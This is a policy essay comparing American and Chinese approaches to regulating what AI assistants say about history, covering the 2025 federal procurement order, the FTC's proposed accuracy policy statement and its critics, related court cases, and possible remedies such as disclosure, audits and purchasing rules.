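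The order required the guidance to allow for technical limits and to let companies comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions or test results. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. If a company breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

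Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting companies evaluate themselves and for doing little to scrutinise existing contracts. These weaknesses make the guidance a poor check on bias, but also less of a threat to free expression, because officials who rarely look closely at a model's answers have few chances to dictate them.

### The consumer protection proposal

Trump's order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private market. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy that would come close to regulating them.

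The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the theory. AI companies have told people, openly or by implication, that their assistants try to give the best answer the technology allows, so users expect accurate answers. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue another aim misleads them, and so breaks the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC's example is a company that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it believes are "historical injustices".

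Ordinary hallucinations don't count as deception under this theory, because the company didn't intend them. A company can also avoid liability by telling users what its model is designed to do, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

The proposal is also part of a dispute with the states. In December 2025 Trump directed the FTC to explain how federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. The main target is a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that companies could break federal law by training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses.

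The FTC announced its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, and took public comments until 31 July. At the end of August, the US government's official journal still listed it as a proposal with no effective date, and no final version seems to have followed. A final version would set out for companies how the FTC reads existing law, but it would not be a binding rule, and the FTC would still have to prove each case.

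### The case for these measures

Supporters of the 2025 order can point out that the government, like any buyer, may choose what it buys. An agency that uses an assistant to summarise historical records needs accurate summaries, and no company has a right to a federal contract. American courts also give the government wide freedom to choose the message of its own programmes.

The case for the FTC's proposal is that free speech doesn't protect fraud. If a company advertises its assistant as "truth-seeking" but secretly trains it to mislead, paying customers have a fair complaint. The company could keep its slant as long as it disclosed it, so the FTC would not be forbidding any opinion.

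The theory also fits some Chinese assistants better than it fits the FTC's own example. When asked about China's place in a press freedom ranking, DeepSeek cited its training as the reason for what was very probably a political restriction. An assistant that repeats the Chinese government's position to an American without disclosing the source also serves an undisclosed aim. But enforcing the law against a company in China would be difficult.

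The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wants the FTC to cover hidden foreign influence explicitly. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) proposes that assistants tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by a hostile government. Companies would also keep records of their main data sources to support their claims of accuracy. FDD compares the disclosure to an existing rule that product endorsers must reveal their ties to the seller.

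This idea is attractive because the state would not have to decide whether a foreign report was true. But it would still have to decide which governments are hostile, and FDD's list of countries that try to influence AI models includes Turkey, a NATO ally. The labels would work best when an assistant searches the web and cites a page from Chinese state media. They would do little about official phrases that a model learned in pretraining, since most of the copies Waight and colleagues found were not on known government or news sites.

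### The critics' case

Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that AI companies must obey the ordinary law on deception and that good motives don't excuse misleading people. But he thinks the FTC has assumed things that it would have to prove. It relies on slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which he considers vague boasts that the law normally ignores. It also relies on a finding that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. That may show that people rely on assistants, but not what they expect of a model's training.

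Sayyed also objects that there may be no single accurate answer against which to measure a distortion. On a contested historical judgement, for example, he says "the best output" is not a fact the FTC can find. This objection applies to moral judgements about the past, but not to a question such as what death toll the Chinese government gave for June 1989.

The proposal's examples all involve "equity" or "left-wing ideology", while it exempts some of companies' safety refusals. Sayyed points out that a user who gets an undisclosed safety refusal also hasn't received what she asked for. He would apply one rule to every undisclosed aim, whatever its politics, and require evidence that consumers expected something else.

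The evidence that companies secretly distort facts is also thin. According to Sayyed, the FTC relies on one Fox News report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. The law scholar Clay Calvert notes that the FTC's examples are almost all hypothetical. He contrasts them with the Oversight Board's tests of ten models, published the same month, which measured how often the models refused to write material critical of particular governments. The models refused 45% of the time when asked for material critical of China's government.

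The comparison reflects badly on the FTC, but it isn't conclusive, because the Gemini pictures were a real distortion and the Board could not explain the refusals. Still, a government that wanted to know whether assistants were hiding unwelcome facts could have started with a test like the Board's. It would probably have found more to worry about in how assistants treat foreign rulers than in the cases the FTC imagined.

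The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, objects to the government trying to correct private companies' ideological slant at all, citing the Supreme Court's warning in *Moody v. NetChoice* against rebalancing private speech. It thinks even compulsory disclosure could be unconstitutional if companies had to describe their choices in the government's politically loaded terms. It also disputes that laws against discrimination make models less accurate. For example, a LinkedIn algorithm once recommended men over women because men applied for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

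TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, notes that the FTC has generally avoided First Amendment problems by regulating only commercial speech. An advertisement for an assistant is clearly commercial speech, but an answer about the causes of the Civil War is much harder to classify that way. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

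### Pressure without an order

An agency can also influence speech without winning a case. The Supreme Court dealt with this in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies and banks in New York, urged them to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights. According to the NRA, she also privately told an insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

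The court ruled unanimously that the NRA could sue. Officials may criticise an organisation and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten a third party to suppress views they dislike. The judges had to assume the NRA's account was true because the case had not gone to trial. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from the claim because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

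The ruling would not stop the FTC from punishing a company for a false advertisement. It would matter if an official hinted that an investigation would be dropped once a company's assistant described slavery differently. Such a hint would be hard to prove, and a company that wanted to avoid a dispute might change the answer.

Users would find it even harder to sue. A month after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court turned away people who blamed federal officials for the removal of their social media posts, because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the companies, were behind the removals. Someone who gets a softened account of slavery from an assistant would face the same problem, and she may not even know it was softened.

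### American history in the museums

The current US government's record offers some evidence of whether it can judge historical accuracy fairly. On 27 March 2025, four months before the AI order, Trump signed an order called "Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History". In it, he accused people of replacing "objective facts" about the country with an ideological story. He told the vice president, who sits on the board of the Smithsonian Institution, to remove "improper ideology" from its museums. He also required that monuments and signs on land run by the Interior Department not "inappropriately disparage Americans past or living" and that they focus on the greatness of the American people's achievements.

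This order does not treat flattering and unflattering errors alike, as a neutral judge would. It targets disparagement, and a sign can disparage a dead American and still be accurate. Its wording is also about as vague as China's ban on harming "the nation's image", so staff who must apply it have the same reason to remove more than they need to.

In January 2026, the National Park Service took down panels in Philadelphia about nine people whom George Washington enslaved in his household there while he was president. The city sued, and in February a federal judge ordered the government to put the panels back. The government appealed, arguing mainly that it may choose its own message on its own property, not that the panels were wrong.

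The museum order shows what this administration means by truth and ideology when it applies those words to the past. It doesn't prove that officials will misuse the AI order, since governments have more freedom over their own museums than over a private company's assistant. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump saying at the AI order's signing that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". A company deciding how its model should describe Washington's slaves would have to interpret the AI order's promise of historical accuracy in light of that remark and the events in Philadelphia.

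A different president would probably choose different examples of ideology and might be no more neutral, which is a reason to limit the power no matter who holds it.

### Is this the same as what China does?

Some of the measures' opponents would put the American government in the same category as the Chinese one. The argument runs like this:

1. China's rules are wrong because they let a state decide which accounts of the past an assistant may give.
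2. The American measures also let a state decide this.
3. It makes no difference that the state calls its preferred account true or neutral, because every government does.

Therefore the American measures are wrong for the same reason.

The point about labels is largely right, as Russia's prosecution of Vladimir Luzgin illustrates. But the American measures give the state much less control, as a comparison on four points shows.

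| | China's rules | The 2025 US order | The FTC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Assistants that companies offer to the public in mainland China | Models that federal agencies buy | AI companies that sell to Americans |
| Penalty | Orders to correct, suspension, possible prosecution | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model | Usually an order to stop, then fines for breaking it |
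| Judicial review | Courts that answer to the Communist Party | Independent courts | Independent courts |
| Does the state name the correct answer? | It bans broad kinds of content and tests for them | It requires accuracy and names one ideology to avoid | It requires accuracy or disclosure, with one-sided examples |

On paper, the 2025 order is much narrower in scope than China's rules. A company that dislikes the order can give up federal contracts and keep selling to everyone else, whereas avoiding China's rules means leaving the Chinese public market. The difference would shrink if companies retrained their models to please the US government and then sold the same models to the public. At the signing, Trump encouraged "all American companies" to reject what he called Marxism in technology. But a company could write separate standing instructions for federal users, which is much cheaper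 than training a second model.

American law also limits the conditions the government can attach when it pays for a service. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups fighting AIDS abroad adopt a policy against prostitution if they wanted federal money. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control what the groups said outside the funded work. An AI company could make a similar argument if an agency buying its services tried to dictate what the company's public assistant said about slavery.

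The penalties are milder in the United States, although an investigation can be expensive even if the company wins. Courts can sometimes stop one early. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, because it was probably retaliation for the group's criticism of Elon Musk's X. The FTC appealed. A Chinese court would be very unlikely to block such a demand against a company that had criticised the Party.

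The Chinese rules and the American measures are most alike in that neither prescribes the wording of a correct answer about any event. Both use broad terms for what the state dislikes, so American companies could end up guessing what officials want, as Chinese companies already do.

An assistant can obey the American truth-seeking principle and still describe any event accurately, including one that embarrasses the United States. China's rules do not allow an assistant to describe June 1989 accurately, so the American measures differ in kind from China's ban. However, officials who wanted to protect a flattering account of the past could use the neutrality principle and the FTC's one-sided examples in a similar way.

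### Four remedies and the power they give the state

A government that wants to protect historical truth has options between doing nothing and judging AI assistants' answers. These options differ in how much they let officials decide.

Disclosure of government demands gives officials the least power, because they would not have to decide whether any answer was true. A law could require AI companies to publish what governments ask them to change, and require the government's own agencies to publish their requests. But disclosure would miss changes a company makes by guessing what a regulator wants. Beijing would also be unlikely to let Chinese companies reveal its requests, so disclosure would work best in countries where the problem is smaller.

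Independent audits can find patterns in assistants' answers that nobody ordered. An auditor could ask an assistant about the killings in Gwangju and in Beijing, in several languages, and publish the differences. The results depend a lot on who chooses the questions. In 2025 a US government testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The finding is believable because it agrees with academic tests, but the centre answers to a government that wants American models to outcompete Chinese ones. Audits by several groups from different countries would be more convincing. There should be no official pass mark for historical answers, because companies would then train their models to give the answers that passed, as they do in China.

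Purchasing rules let the state decide what its own staff use, which is reasonable as long as the effects stop there. Bans on particular models can also reach the public. In early 2025, Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government systems, several American states barred it from official devices, and Italy blocked the app for the public. These governments mainly cited data security and privacy, not what DeepSeek tells people about history.

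Banning an assistant only from official devices leaves everyone else free to use it, while banning it for the whole public takes away its help with mathematics as well as its slanted history, and treats people as unable to judge what they read. In January 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a law that could ban TikTok, but it relied on the Chinese-owned app's collection of personal data, not on the risk that China might manipulate what Americans saw. A ban would also be hard to enforce against open-weight models such as Qwen, because people already have copies.

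Rules on content give the state the most power, because an official or a judge has to compare an assistant's answer with some approved version of the facts. They are easiest to defend when they cover only what a company says about its own product. Sayyed suggests limiting the FTC's theory to checkable claims, such as whether an assistant followed a stated restriction or consulted the sources it named. A court could then find that DeepSeek had misled the user who asked about press freedom without deciding how free the Chinese press is.
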